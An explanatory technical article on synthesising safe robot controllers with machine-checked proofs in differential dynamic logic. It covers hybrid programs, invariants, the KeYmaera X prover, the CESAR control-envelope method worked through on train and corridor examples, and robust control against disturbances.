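# Synthesising robot control programs together with proofs of safety, and using them to make learned controllers safe

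## Hybrid programs, safety statements and machine-checked proofs

A robot controller is software that reads sensors and sets motors, brakes or steering many times a second. Formally verifying a controller means proving in mathematical logic that the software, together with the machine it drives, can never reach a state its designers have declared unsafe, such as a collision. In program synthesis, a computer generates the controller, or the conditions under which each of its actions is safe, along with the proof. Both verification and synthesis start from a model that combines program steps, which happen instantly, with differential equations, which describe how positions and speeds change over time. Such a model, written as a short program, is called a *hybrid program*. The *plant* is the physical system under control, as described by the differential equations.

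Machine learning makes such proofs harder to obtain and more valuable. A learned controller is usually a neural network produced by training, so no engineer has written down the rule by which it picks its actions. It can do very well in tests and much worse when conditions differ slightly from those tests. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) is a benchmark for policies, here neural networks that turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. Two policies succeeded on 94% and 95% of its tasks under clean conditions, but on only 58% and 50% under disturbances such as blurred images and delayed actions. Six policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58% success when the camera was changed and 60% when the robot was changed. Training on more varied images is only a partial remedy. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which keeps the tasks the same and changes only the hardware and its set-up,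 found that such training did not help with faults that leave the images unchanged.

A robot arm that misses a cup usually hurts nobody, so these figures do not measure safety. They do show how poorly a test score predicts behaviour in conditions that the test left out. More testing can only partly solve this, because positions and speeds take infinitely many values. Platzer (2019) points out in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that even an endless series of experiments could not try every action in every state. A proof can cover all of those states at once, but it requires a model of how the machine moves.

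The task in verification is to prove that an existing controller is safe. In synthesis, the engineer supplies the plant, the available actions and the safety requirement, and an algorithm has to find the rest, which is usually the difficult part. In their paper on *CESAR*, a synthesis method for hybrid programs, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) observe that engineers are good at listing what a machine can do, but that working out exactly when each action is safe takes insight into control, and most first designs are wrong.

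Size is a further obstacle to verifying learned or table-driven controllers. The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X takes its decisions from a table covering half a trillion regions of the state space, and Platzer judges that nobody could have verified it without a symbolic summary of that table. The usual solution is to verify a simpler control program, called a *control envelope*, which permits several actions in each state, all of them proved safe. A separate check can then restrict the complicated controller to those actions while the robot runs.

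### The language of hybrid programs

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) defines hybrid programs by a grammar with six constructs. Many models add a seventh, the free choice of a value. In the table, α and β stand for hybrid programs, x for a variable, e for an arithmetic expression and Q for a logical formula.

| Notation | Construct | Effect |
|---|---|---|
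| `x := e` | assignment | x takes the value of e at once |
| `x := *` | free choice of a value | x takes any real value |
| `?Q` | test | the run goes on if Q is true and is void otherwise |
| `α ; β` | sequence | α runs, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | choice | either α or β runs |
| `α*` | repetition | α runs any number of times, possibly none |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | differential equation with a domain | x follows the equation for any length of time, possibly zero, while Q stays true |

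A state assigns a real number to every variable. A program's meaning is a relation between states that specifies which end states the program can reach from each starting state. Because the program leaves some choices open, a starting state may lead to many end states or none.

A failed test removes the current run from the set of possible runs, rather than crashing the program or triggering an alternative. Tests can therefore narrow a choice. The program `x := * ; ?(0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 5)` sets x to an arbitrary value between 0 and 5, and `(?Q ; α) ∪ (?¬Q ; β)` is an if-then-else, since only one of the tests can succeed. A test in front of an action is a *guard*, a condition that must hold before the program may take the action.

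The notation does not specify how open choices are resolved, and Platzer gives two reasons for this. First, it is hard to know what the car in front will do, so the model should allow for every possibility. Second, the model can deliberately leave the machine's own decisions open. A program that may either accelerate or brake is easier to analyse than a detailed controller that weighs fuel, comfort and speed limits, and one proof about the simpler program covers every detailed controller whose behaviour stays within what that program allows. The second reason is why hybrid programs are useful for learned controllers.

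A differential equation likewise has no fixed duration. Motion may stop at any moment while the domain Q is true and must stop before Q becomes false. Variables without their own equation stay constant during the motion. A typical model has the form `(ctrl ; plant)*`, which repeats a control decision followed by a stretch of motion. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses this form for a waypoint-following vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving cars.

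### Safety as a formula, with a train as the example

*Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, is first-order logic over the real numbers with an extra operator for each hybrid program. The formula `[α]Q` is true in a state if Q is true after every run of α that starts there. Its counterpart `⟨α⟩Q` needs only one such run and serves for goals that a system should be able to reach. Most safety claims have the form

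`P → [α]Q`

which means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after all runs of α. The formula is *valid* if it is true in every state, whatever the numbers are.

A safety condition that holds after every run of a hybrid program usually also holds at all times during a run. *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (Platzer, 2025) explains that repetitions and differential equations may stop at any point, so a moment in the middle of one run is also the end of a shorter run. A proof about the end of every run therefore rules out a train that overshoots a signal and then reverses, even though that train ends up in a safe position.

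A train that must stop in time serves as the standard example. Its position is p, its speed v, and e is the point it must not pass; the network's scheduler sets e, and beyond it there may be other trains. The train can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. T is the longest time that can go by between two control decisions. Kabra and colleagues use the following model, which they adapted from an earlier one of the European Train Control System:

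```
A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ e − p > v²/(2B)
  →
[ ( ( (?G ; a := A) ∪ (a := −B) ) ;
    t := 0 ;
    { p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 }
  )* ]  e − p > 0
```

The top line states the assumptions. In the loop, the controller either accelerates, which it may do only if the guard G is true, or brakes, which it may always do. It then resets a timer, and the train moves. The timer runs at rate 1 and the domain contains t ≤ T, so the controller acts again within T seconds. The domain also contains v ≥ 0 because braking stops a train but does not push it backwards. The last line ends with the safety requirement that the train is still short of e.

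G is an unknown condition on distance, speed and delay that a synthesis method has to find. Setting G = false would make the proof easier, but the train would then only ever brake. Also removing the unguarded braking action would be worse, because with no action available the loop body would have no runs, and any claim about all runs would be vacuously true. Kabra and colleagues therefore require that a solution always leave at least one action available, which in the train model is braking.

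### What a proof about a loop must establish

A proof in dL breaks a program into smaller programs, step by step, until only arithmetic remains. The axiom for choice is `[α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P`, which means that all runs of the choice are safe exactly when all runs of α and all runs of β are safe. For a sequence, `[α ; β]P` becomes `[α][β]P`. An assignment becomes a substitution, and a test `[?Q]P` becomes `Q → P`.

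Loops resist this treatment because unrolling them never ends. The way out is induction, and induction needs a *loop invariant*, a formula J that is true whenever the loop comes round. For the train, J consists of the assumptions on A, B, T and v together with

e − p > v²/(2B).

The right-hand side is the braking distance. A train travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 200 metres to stop, so the invariant holds as long as the train has more than 200 metres left. Given J, a proof has to establish three things.

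**J is true at the start.** For the train this is immediate, because the formula lists every part of J among its assumptions.

**One round of the loop preserves J.** If J is true, it must still be true after one control decision and one period of motion. The axiom for choice splits this into a case for braking and a case for acceleration. While the train brakes, the distance to e and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so J stays true. While it accelerates, J stays true only if the train began with enough spare distance. G must guarantee this, so J and G together must imply `[a := A ; plant] e − p > v²/(2B)`, where `plant` stands for the timer reset and the motion.

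**J implies the safety requirement.** Since B is positive, v²/(2B) is never negative, so e − p > v²/(2B) gives e − p > 0.

The safety requirement e − p > 0 cannot itself serve as the invariant, because the train's motion does not always preserve it. A train one metre short of e at 20 metres per second satisfies the requirement but will violate it a moment later whatever the controller does. The invariant must therefore exclude states that are still safe but in which the controller can no longer prevent a violation. This is why finding an invariant takes insight into the physics, although checking one is largely routine.

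### Proving things about motion without solving the equations

The preservation step still contains a differential equation. If the equation has a simple solution, the proof can use it. After t seconds of braking, the train's position is p + vt − Bt²/2, so a claim about the motion becomes a claim about this polynomial for all t ≥ 0. But most differential equations have no closed-form solution, and even when one exists, the resulting arithmetic can be undecidable, as Platzer notes.

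A *differential invariant* is a formula that can be proved to stay true throughout the motion without solving the differential equation. The proof uses induction again, with an infinitely small step in place of a round of the loop. It shows that the formula is true at the start and that the rates of change of its terms, which the differential equation already gives, keep it true.

For the braking train, take the spare distance d = e − p − v²/(2B). Its rate of change is

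d′ = −p′ − v·v′/B = −v − v·(−B)/B = −v + v = 0.

So d stays constant while the train brakes, and stays positive if it started positive, which completes the braking case. For acceleration, v′ = A and the same calculation gives d′ = −v(1 + A/B), which is negative whenever the train is moving. Acceleration therefore reduces the spare distance, and the proof must show that the distance cannot run out within T seconds.

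A second rule, the *differential cut*, is used here. Once a fact C is proved to hold throughout the motion, it can be added to the domain and used in later steps. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) gives a compact statement of both rules. For the accelerating train, let v₀ and p₀ be the speed and position when the timer was reset. Both sides of v = v₀ + At grow at rate A, so the equation is a differential invariant. Once it is added to the domain, p = p₀ + v₀t + At²/2 is also a differential invariant, because both sides now grow at rate v₀ + At. The rest of the proof is arithmetic about t between 0 and T.

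These rules can prove more than the train example shows. For polynomial differential equations and invariants in real arithmetic, dL's axioms suffice to prove every true invariant and refute every false one. Platzer gives the exact conditions for this result. Checking a proposed invariant of this kind is therefore a solved problem in principle, but the computation may take too long, or nobody may propose the right invariant.

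### Arithmetic and its cost

Once a dL proof has eliminated the programs, it is left with formulas about real numbers with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". *Quantifier elimination* turns such a formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers. For instance, "there is a real number x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c. If the original formula has no free variables, the result is either true or false. Alfred Tarski showed in the mid-twentieth century that this always works for formulas built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers.

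It can also be very slow. In the worst case, the running time is doubly exponential, growing like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of times the formula switches between "for all" and "there exists". In practice, the running time is erratic. Mitsch and Platzer (2020), in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*, remark that a single superfluous assumption can make the difference between getting an answer within a second and having none after a day. Much of the skill in these proofs is therefore in discarding facts before calling the solver.

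An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") handles the same formulas by searching for counterexamples. It decides whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula with arithmetic true. To prove a claim, one gives the solver the claim's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the claim holds everywhere; if some do, the solver returns them as a counterexample. On hard nonlinear formulas, it may return "unknown" or run out of time. Z3 is the SMT solver that appears most often in this field. A proof log in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) shows the typical division of labour. The proof script supplies a loop invariant, the prover splits the loop into separate proof obligations within a fraction of a second, and the script sends arithmetic to Z3.

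### KeYmaera X and its trusted core

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL, and researchers have used it on ground robots, train control and ACAS X. A prover can have bugs, so a proof is only as trustworthy as the code that checked it. In KeYmaera X, proofs are checked by a core that Mitsch and Platzer count at about 2,000 lines, out of 64,000 in the whole system. The core of its predecessor, KeYmaera 3, had 105,000 lines.

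The reduction comes from the form of the axioms. KeYmaera 3 stored proof rules as templates and used a matching mechanism to adapt them to new situations. This was harmless for most rules, but Mitsch and Platzer show that, unless blocked, it would have made the loop rule unsound. The mechanism could carry facts about the starting state into the preservation step, where they may no longer be true because the loop has already run several times. The programmers had to foresee and block every such case. KeYmaera X instead stores each axiom as one fixed formula, 54 of them in the 2020 count, and uses a single mechanism to replace the symbols in a formula with actual programs and conditions. A team that included Platzer, who created dL, has also confirmed the logic's soundness in two other proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

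Everything that searches for proofs, including some 400 tactics, the invariant generators and the user interface, sits outside the core. A faulty tactic may miss a proof or waste time, but it cannot produce a false theorem, because the core checks each inference. A heuristic, a numerical program or a neural network can therefore propose proof steps without having to be trusted.

In recent work, Qian and Platzer used a checker based on dL to test three established tools that numerically enclose the solutions of differential equations. They extracted 17 certificates from the tools' runs. The checker confirmed all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. An enclosure may still be correct even if its certificate is rejected, but the rejections led Qian and Platzer to implementation faults in both Flow* and JuliaReach. They used these faults to construct problems on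 which the two tools gave wrong answers.

The guarantee does not cover the arithmetic or whether the model matches the real system. KeYmaera X passes the arithmetic to Z3 or to the commercial system Mathematica. It can demand a checkable witness for some formulas instead of relying on the solver's answer, but according to Platzer this works only for problems of medium difficulty. Depending on these solvers also slows checking. Qian and Platzer wrote their fast checker in Lean, another proof assistant, and it checked all 10,001 steps of one certificate in 103 seconds, while KeYmaera X needed 459 seconds for the first ten. Platzer illustrates the limits of the model with a proof about a bouncing ball, which would not make a car safer if its file were renamed "car".

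### Searching by counterexample and learning by reward

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* is a loop with two components. One proposes a candidate, such as an invariant, a guard or a whole controller. The other, often an SMT solver, searches for a counterexample, which is a case in which the candidate fails. Each new candidate must handle every counterexample found so far. Suppose the first component proposes "e − p > 10" as an invariant for the train. The checker can return a train 11 metres short of e at 20 metres per second, which will run past e even under full braking. This counterexample shows that the formula must include speed. If the checker can prove that no counterexample exists, the last candidate is correct for all states. In general, the loop is not guaranteed to reach that point, because there may be infinitely many wrong candidates.

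*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error. The learner tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training makes actions that have tended to lead to good outcomes more likely. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each state is called a *policy*. For the train, the reward might rise with the distance covered and drop sharply if the train passes e. Because the method needs only a way to carry out actions and observe the results, it suits machines whose physics is hard to write down as equations. However, a policy with a high average reward may still fail in states that seldom or never came up in training. Platzer stresses that although learning can treat the machine as a black box, a guarantee about what has been learned requires an explicit model.

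## Synthesising the conditions under which each action is safe

The train model in the previous section left only the guard G on acceleration blank. An engineer can fill it by guessing a condition, attempting the proof, studying why it failed and guessing again. *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, 2023) reports that one controller for freight trains took more than 30 proof attempts. CESAR (Control Envelope Synthesis via Angelic Refinements) automates the search. It finds a guard for each action and the condition under which the system may start.

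### The template and its two requirements

CESAR accepts problems of one fixed shape:

```
assum ∧ I
  →
[ ( ( (?G₁ ; act₁) ∪ (?G₂ ; act₂) ∪ … ) ;
    t := 0 ;
    { x′ = f(x), t′ = 1  &  domain ∧ t ≤ T }
  )* ]  safe
```

The engineer writes everything except the starting condition I and the guards G₁, G₂ and so on. For the train, I is e − p > v²/(2B). `assum` holds the modelling assumptions, such as positive braking power, which must stay true from one round to the next. Each action is a short program that takes no time, always has at least one run and does not change the variables in `safe`.

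Kabra and colleagues count a choice of I and guards as a solution if it meets two requirements:

1. The completed formula is valid, and `assum ∧ I` is a loop invariant that proves it.
2. In every state that satisfies `assum ∧ I`, at least one guard is true, so the controller always has a proved action to fall back on.

Setting I to false satisfies these requirements, but only because it leaves the system with no permitted starting state, so the solution is useless. Kabra and colleagues therefore rank solutions. A solution is better if its I covers more states, or if it has the same I and more permissive guards. Any two solutions combine into one that is at least as good as both, and a best solution always exists.

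This ranking makes sense because a learned controller inside a control envelope can choose between actions only where the guards allow more than one. An envelope that is too cautious is still safe, but it stops the learned controller from choosing actions that would also have been safe.

### Why the largest safe set is harder to find than one controller

Much earlier research looked for a single controller that works. Jha (2011), in *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION*, synthesised the switching conditions for systems such as a thermostat and an automatic transmission. Deductive tools generated examples, and a learning algorithm generalised from them to candidate conditions, within a structure the user had assumed. Counterexample-guided synthesis divides the work in a similar way. It suits the search for one controller because a single failing case is enough to reject a candidate.

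A counterexample-guided loop can detect a guard that permits too much, but not one that permits too little. Suppose a candidate guard forbids a train travelling at 20 metres per second from accelerating unless it has 400 metres left. Every run of this train is safe, so the checker has no counterexample to return. Showing that the guard is too strict requires finding a more permissive envelope and proving it safe, which is another synthesis problem. Finding a controller means finding one candidate that is safe in all states, whereas the best envelope must be at least as good as all other solutions. Kabra and colleagues point out that this second problem does not fit the pattern that counterexample-guided methods solve.

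### The ideal solution as a formula with a loop

CESAR instead starts from an exact description of the best solution and simplifies it. The description rests on the idea of a *controllable invariant*, a set of safe states from each of which some available action keeps the system in the set. As a formula, I is a controllable invariant if

I → safe and I → `[act₁ ; plant] I` ∨ `[act₂ ; plant] I` ∨ …

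are both valid, where `plant` again stands for the timer reset and the motion. Any controllable invariant I yields guards at once. The guard for an action is `[act ; plant] I`, which permits the action exactly when it is certain to keep the system in I until the next decision. In the other direction, every solution contains a controllable invariant. The best envelope is therefore the one that comes from the largest controllable invariant.

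Ordinary dL has no direct way to describe that largest set. The formula `[α]safe` covers all runs of α, including those in which the train accelerates in every round, whereas the question here is whether the controller *can* stay safe if it chooses well. Kabra and colleagues therefore use differential game logic, an extension of dL in which each open choice belongs to one of two players. The symbol ∩ marks a choice that the controller makes in its own interest. The environment decides how long each stretch of motion lasts, up to T, and how many rounds there are. With this notation, the largest controllable invariant is

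I_opt = `[ ( (act₁ ∩ act₂ ∩ …) ; plant )* ] safe`

It is true in exactly those states from which a perfect controller could keep the system safe forever.

A robot cannot use this formula directly, because it would have to solve a game with an unlimited number of rounds before every decision. The guards must instead be plain arithmetic on measured quantities. CESAR obtains such guards by restricting the controller until the game is simple enough to solve. A controller that can win under these restrictions can also win without them, so every state found this way is controllable. The only drawback is that the restrictions may exclude some states from which an unrestricted controller could win.

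### One fallback action held forever

Under the most severe handicap, the controller picks one action at the start and never changes it. For the train, this action is braking. The formula becomes `[(a := −B ; plant)*] safe`. Every round of this loop does the same thing, so CESAR replaces the loop with a single stretch of braking of any length and drops the time limit t ≤ T.

This replacement is valid only if the action satisfies *action permanence*, meaning that repeating it after some motion changes nothing, so `act ; plant ; act` is equivalent to `act ; plant`. The assignment `a := −B` is permanent because setting the acceleration to −B a second time has no effect. By contrast, `a := a − 1` is not permanent because each repetition makes the train brake harder, so a train that executes it once moves differently from one that executes it every two seconds. Actions that set a control variable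 to a constant, such as switching a machine to a particular mode, are generally permanent.

Without the loop, the rest is school mechanics. After t seconds of braking, the train's speed is v − Bt and it has covered vt − Bt²/2. The formula therefore means that

for all t ≥ 0, if v − Bt ≥ 0 then e − p > vt − Bt²/2.

The distance covered is greatest when the train comes to rest, at t = v/B, and at that moment it equals v²/(2B). Quantifier elimination accordingly returns

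e − p > v²/(2B).

This is the loop invariant from the previous section, which CESAR has now derived without being given it.

The guard on acceleration follows from the general recipe: after one round of acceleration, the train must still be able to stop in time. The worst case is a round that lasts the full T seconds. In that time the train covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches speed v + AT, from which it needs a further (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop. The guard is therefore

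e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

The train from the previous section, at v = 20 m/s and B = 1 m/s², needs more than 200 metres to stop. Suppose A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 2 s. If the train accelerates for two seconds, it covers 41 metres and reaches 21 m/s, and braking from that speed takes 220.5 metres. It may therefore accelerate only if it has more than 261.5 metres left before e. If it has between 200 and 261.5 metres left, it must brake. The synthesised guard for braking is "true", because braking leaves the spare distance unchanged.

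The algorithm keeps A, B and T as symbols, so one run covers every train and every control rate. If the controller decides every half second instead of every two seconds, the threshold in the example falls from 261.5 to about 215 metres.

The single action can differ between states. In one test problem, a sled slides downhill towards a wall and can only steer left or right. Steering left forever is safe from some positions, and steering right forever is safe from others. CESAR includes every state from which at least one of the two is safe.

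### Switching between fallback actions

Holding one action forever is enough for the train, because if full braking cannot keep it safe, no other sequence of actions can. Other machines have to change their action at the right moment. Kabra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in an L-shaped corridor. The robot moves at constant speed V, either left or down, and can neither stop nor reverse. The corridor is 2R wide. One arm runs in from the right, and the other leads down without end. The first arm continues to the left past the corner for a distance of 2R and ends in a wall.

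Moving left forever always ends at that wall. Moving down forever is safe only if the robot is already in line with the downward arm. A controller that must hold one action forever can therefore guarantee safety only from the downward arm, even though a robot anywhere in the arm to the right could stay safe by moving left to the corner and then down.

CESAR captures such strategies by allowing the controller up to n switches. Let I⁰ be the set of states in which holding one action forever is safe. Then Iⁿ⁺¹ consists of Iⁿ and the states from which the controller can safely reach Iⁿ by holding some permanent action for a while. The controller chooses its intended switching time θ in advance, but the environment controls the length of each round, so the next chance to act may come at any time between θ and θ + T. The system must therefore be in Iⁿ throughout that window.

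Suppose that R = 1 metre, V = 0.5 m/s and T = 1 s, and that the robot is in the right-hand arm, 4 metres from the centre line of the downward arm. Going left, it enters the opening after 6 seconds and leaves it after 10. Any θ between 6 and 9 seconds works, because the window from θ to θ + 1 then falls within the opening. At V = 3 m/s, the robot crosses the opening in two thirds of a second, so no choice of θ guarantees that it gets a chance to turn while it is there. The right-hand arm is thus controllable only if VT < 2R, meaning that the robot travels less than the width of the corridor between two decisions.

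Under this condition, one switch yields the controllable invariant

(y > −R ∧ |x| < R) ∨ (x > −R ∧ |y| < R),

where x increases to the right, y increases downwards, and both are zero at the centre of the corner. The guard for going left is x > −R + VT, which stops the robot from overshooting the opening during the coming round. With the numbers above, it may continue left until it is half a metre past the centre line. The dead end beyond the corner stays outside the invariant. A robot there has not hit anything yet, but neither of its two actions will get it out.

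A real controller wakes at least every T seconds to check the guards again, rather than sleeping until θ. The proof that each Iⁿ is still a controllable invariant relies on permanence, which lets a controller that wakes early choose the same action again without disturbing the plan.

CESAR keeps adding switches until Iⁿ⁺¹ equals Iⁿ or n reaches a limit set by the user. In the corridor, a second switch adds nothing, so no larger number will either. In some systems, Iⁿ⁺¹ never equals Iⁿ. Kabra and colleagues mention a car that has to keep a constant speed on a circular track. It needs to steer forever and has no final action to settle on. They accept this restriction because a fallback controller only has to bring the machine to a safe stop.

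### Testing whether the set is the largest possible

If a further switch adds nothing, the result is the best that any finite number of switches between permanent actions can achieve, but it might still be smaller than I_opt. The optimality test therefore builds up a set U of states from which the environment can force a violation whatever the controller does. If every state that satisfies the assumptions is in I or in U, then I is the largest controllable invariant.

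One way to enlarge U is to work backwards one round at a time, adding the states from which the environment can force the system into U within one round. For the train this never finishes, because a train slightly too close to e may brake for a long time before it passes e, and each backward step covers at most T seconds.

A second technique compares two copies of the system. One copy always takes a particular action, such as braking, while the other may take any action. If the first copy always does at least as well on a chosen measure of safety, the second copy's extra options don't help. It is then enough to test whether the first copy ends in a violation, which involves no controller choices. For example, railway engineers would take for granted that if full braking cannot save a train, accelerating cannot either. The comparison expresses this argument as a formula that a prover can check.

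### Results on eight problems

Kabra and colleagues assembled eight test problems, some from earlier publications, and ran CESAR on a laptop. KeYmaera X then checked every result.

| Problem | Task | Synthesis (s) | Checking (s) | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | stop before e | 14 | 9 | yes |
| Sled | steer around a wall while sliding downhill | 20 | 8 | yes |
| Intersection | cross before the light turns red, or stop before the crossing | 49 | 44 | yes |
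| Parachute | open a parachute in time to stay below a speed limit | 46 | 8 | no |
| Curvebot | drive straight or in circles without hitting a point obstacle | 26 | 9 | no |
| Coolant | absorb enough heat by a deadline without discharging too much water | 49 | 20 | yes |
| Corridor | turn the corner without hitting a wall | 20 | 8 | yes |
| Power station | deliver a quota of energy by a deadline without emptying the store | 26 | 17 | yes |

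All eight solutions passed the check in KeYmaera X, so their safety does not depend on CESAR's own code being free of bugs. The entries in the last column have weaker support because Kabra and colleagues tested optimality by hand, although the synthesis was automatic.

The coolant, corridor and power station examples need switching between actions. The power station can either charge its store or deliver energy. Charging forever is safe only once the station has met its quota. With one switch, CESAR also finds the states in which the station has enough in store to deliver the rest of the quota and then go back to charging. With two switches, it adds the states in which the station must first charge, then deliver, then charge again, which completes the set of safe states.

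The problems are small, with at most three actions each and, in most cases, only a handful of changing quantities. They are varied enough to show that the method can derive more than braking distances, but they give little idea of how well it would work on a robot arm with six or seven joints. The guards can also be hard for an engineer to read and review, although a computer can evaluate them quickly. The guard for coasting through the intersection repeats so many clauses that the paper labels each with a letter and explains it separately.

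### Train controllers designed by hand

The train problem allows a direct comparison with human work. In 2009, Platzer and Quesel, in *European Train Control System*, started from the official informal specification and found that it left out the constraints needed to prevent collisions. They worked these out one at a time. First they determined from which states a braking train can still comply with its limits, then which new limits the track-side computer may send, and finally how far ahead a train must begin to brake. For a train that has to stop at e, their answer to the last question is a distance of

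v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

With the numbers used earlier, this is 200 + 1.5 × 41 = 261.5 metres. Multiplying out the brackets gives CESAR's guard. The 2009 formula adds the spare distance used up by a round of acceleration to the current braking distance, while CESAR's adds the distance covered in that round to the braking distance afterwards.

Once Platzer and Quesel had the constraints, the prover took about four minutes to show, without human help, that the complete system was safe. Finding the constraints was the hard part, and CESAR automates it.

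Their study nevertheless goes well beyond CESAR's version of the problem. It covers speed limits as well as stopping points, and it proves that trains can still reach every point on the track if the track-side computer permits it, which rules out a system that is safe only because its trains never move. It also allows for a disturbance of up to u in the acceleration, such as from wind or friction. The braking power in the formula then becomes B − u and the acceleration A + u. If u is 0.1 m/s², the distance in the example rises from 261.5 metres to about 291.

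Realistic physics can make the problem much harder, as a later controller for American freight trains shows. In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer included slopes, curves, resistance that grows with speed, and air brakes whose force builds up gradually along the train. These effects influence one another. For example, a train that slows on an uphill stretch meets less resistance, and its position determines which slope it will be on next. As a result, the exact stopping distance involves functions that quantifier elimination cannot handle. Kabra and colleagues derived simpler upper bounds by hand, starting with a crude bound and refining it one effect at a time, and proved in KeYmaera X that a controller using them never passes e. According to Kabra, the proof script ran to 2,545 lines.

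In a simulation of a 77-car train running through a dip in the track, the verified controller stopped 332 feet (about 100 metres) short of the limit. An existing braking algorithm stopped 2,021 feet (about 600 metres) short with its built-in safety margin, and overran the limit by 9 feet without it. The researchers chose this stopping point because it was difficult for the existing algorithm, so the gap will often be smaller. A tight envelope is still useful, because stopping trains 600 metres early wastes track.

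### Arithmetic, approximation and the fixed template

CESAR has not reproduced the freight controller, and there are several reasons why such problems are out of its reach.

One difficulty is how long quantifier elimination takes. CESAR calls it repeatedly, and an unnecessarily long formula from one call slows the next, so CESAR simplifies formulas at every stage. In the curvebot problem, one intermediate result fills several lines but means only that the robot is not at the obstacle. CESAR solves the whole problem in 26 seconds with simplification, but had not finished after 20 minutes without it. Simplification also shortened the final formulas for the coolant problem by 92%, but those for the parachute by only 5%. It only postpones the difficulty, because the worst-case complexity of quantifier elimination stays the same.

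Differential equations without a usable solution cause a different kind of loss. For example, the solution for a falling parachutist's speed involves hyperbolic functions. In such cases CESAR calls Pegasus, a tool that searches for differential invariants. Pegasus finds that a parachutist falling more slowly than the terminal speed, at which air resistance balances gravity, will continue to do so. From this CESAR derives a guard that permits opening the parachute if the terminal speed with it open is below the limit and the parachutist is falling no faster than that terminal speed.

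This is safe but too strict. Suppose the limit is 8 m/s, the terminal speed with an open parachute is 5 m/s, and the person is falling at 6 m/s. Opening the parachute would slow the fall towards 5 m/s and keep it below the limit, but the guard forbids opening it. In the curvebot problem, the starting condition is the best possible, but a guard may forbid turning if the obstacle lies anywhere on the resulting circle, even when the robot would have time to change course before reaching it. Approximation can also leave no action available, so CESAR checks for this separately before it returns an approximate solution.

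The template is the most basic restriction. It gives the controller a finite list of actions, such as "accelerate at rate A" or "brake at rate B", whereas many learned controllers output any value in a range, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. It requires the controller to act at least every T seconds, which excludes controllers that react to events. It cannot represent a second vehicle that makes its own decisions, and it expresses safety but not the goal of reaching a destination. In 2023, Kabra listed free choices of value, event-triggered control and adversarial agents as future work. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced the template with arbitrary hybrid games, in which the engineer can assign each choice to the controller or to the environment.

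## Robust control as a game against the environment

CESAR's guard for the train treats the braking power B as a known constant, but real brakes vary with weather, wear and load. Suppose an engineer knows only that the brakes deliver between 80% and 100% of their nominal 1 m/s². From 20 m/s, the train needs between 200 metres and 20²/(2 × 0.8) = 250 metres to stop. If it starts braking 230 metres before e, it stops in time with brakes at full strength but overruns e by 20 metres with brakes at 80%. Since the strength of the brakes isn't known in advance, the controller has to start braking while more than 250 metres remain.

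Solving a *robust control problem* means finding a controller that meets its goal for every disturbance or parameter value in a stated range. A disturbance might be weak brakes, a gust of wind, a surgeon's hand pushing on a tool, or a car ahead that brakes suddenly.

### Who has to choose first

In a robust control problem, *there is* a control choice that keeps the system safe *for every* disturbance. Reversing the order, so that for every disturbance there is a safe control choice, makes the problem easier, because the controller can then choose its action based on the disturbance. For example, a train controller could wait until 200 metres to brake on a day with good brakes. Similarly, a player of rock, paper, scissors who sees the opponent's move first can always beat it, but no single move beats everything the opponent could play.

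A robot makes many choices, so the phrases alternate: there is a first choice such that, for every first disturbance, there is a second choice such that, for every second disturbance, and so on. Each choice may depend on earlier disturbances but not on later ones. A drone that has drifted left in a gust can steer back to the right, but it can't base that correction on the direction of the next gust.

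For the train, weak brakes are the worst case in every state, so an engineer can use 0.8 instead of 1 for B in the guard from the previous section. This raises the distance needed for further acceleration from 261.5 to about 317 metres. Platzer and Quesel dealt with wind and friction in much the same way. This shortcut fails when the worst disturbance depends on the state. For a drone between two walls, the most dangerous gust blows towards the nearer wall, so no single gust is the worst case in every state.

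Counterexample-guided synthesis is one way to search for robust controls. Ghosh (2019), in *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the search as a zero-sum game, in which one side wins exactly when the other loses. A learner proposes controls, and an oracle answers with a disturbance that defeats them. The learner's problem grows with each round if it must handle every disturbance found so far, but if it handles only the latest one, the search can cycle forever, like a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each move only has to beat the last.

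### Worst cases, averages and energy

A worst-case guarantee covers every disturbance in the range, however unlikely, while a probabilistic guarantee limits how often the system may fail. Suppose the brakes have full strength in 999 stops out of 1,000 and are 20% weaker in the remaining one. A controller that starts braking at 210 metres then stops safely with 99.9% probability, but on a network with 10,000 such stops a day it would cause about ten overruns of 40 metres each. The worst-case controller prevents these overruns by starting to brake at least 40 metres earlier at every stop.

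A worst-case guarantee also requires less knowledge than a probabilistic one, because the engineer needs only the limits of the disturbance range, not an estimate of how likely each disturbance is. The likelihood of rare disturbances is the hardest to estimate. Some methods optimise an average instead. *Stochastic Robust Linear W-infinity Control via Dynamic Output Feedback* (2026), for example, bases its control problem on the expected value of a cost. A controller can have a good average and still cause a rare disaster, so the average is weak evidence that a robot never hits anyone.

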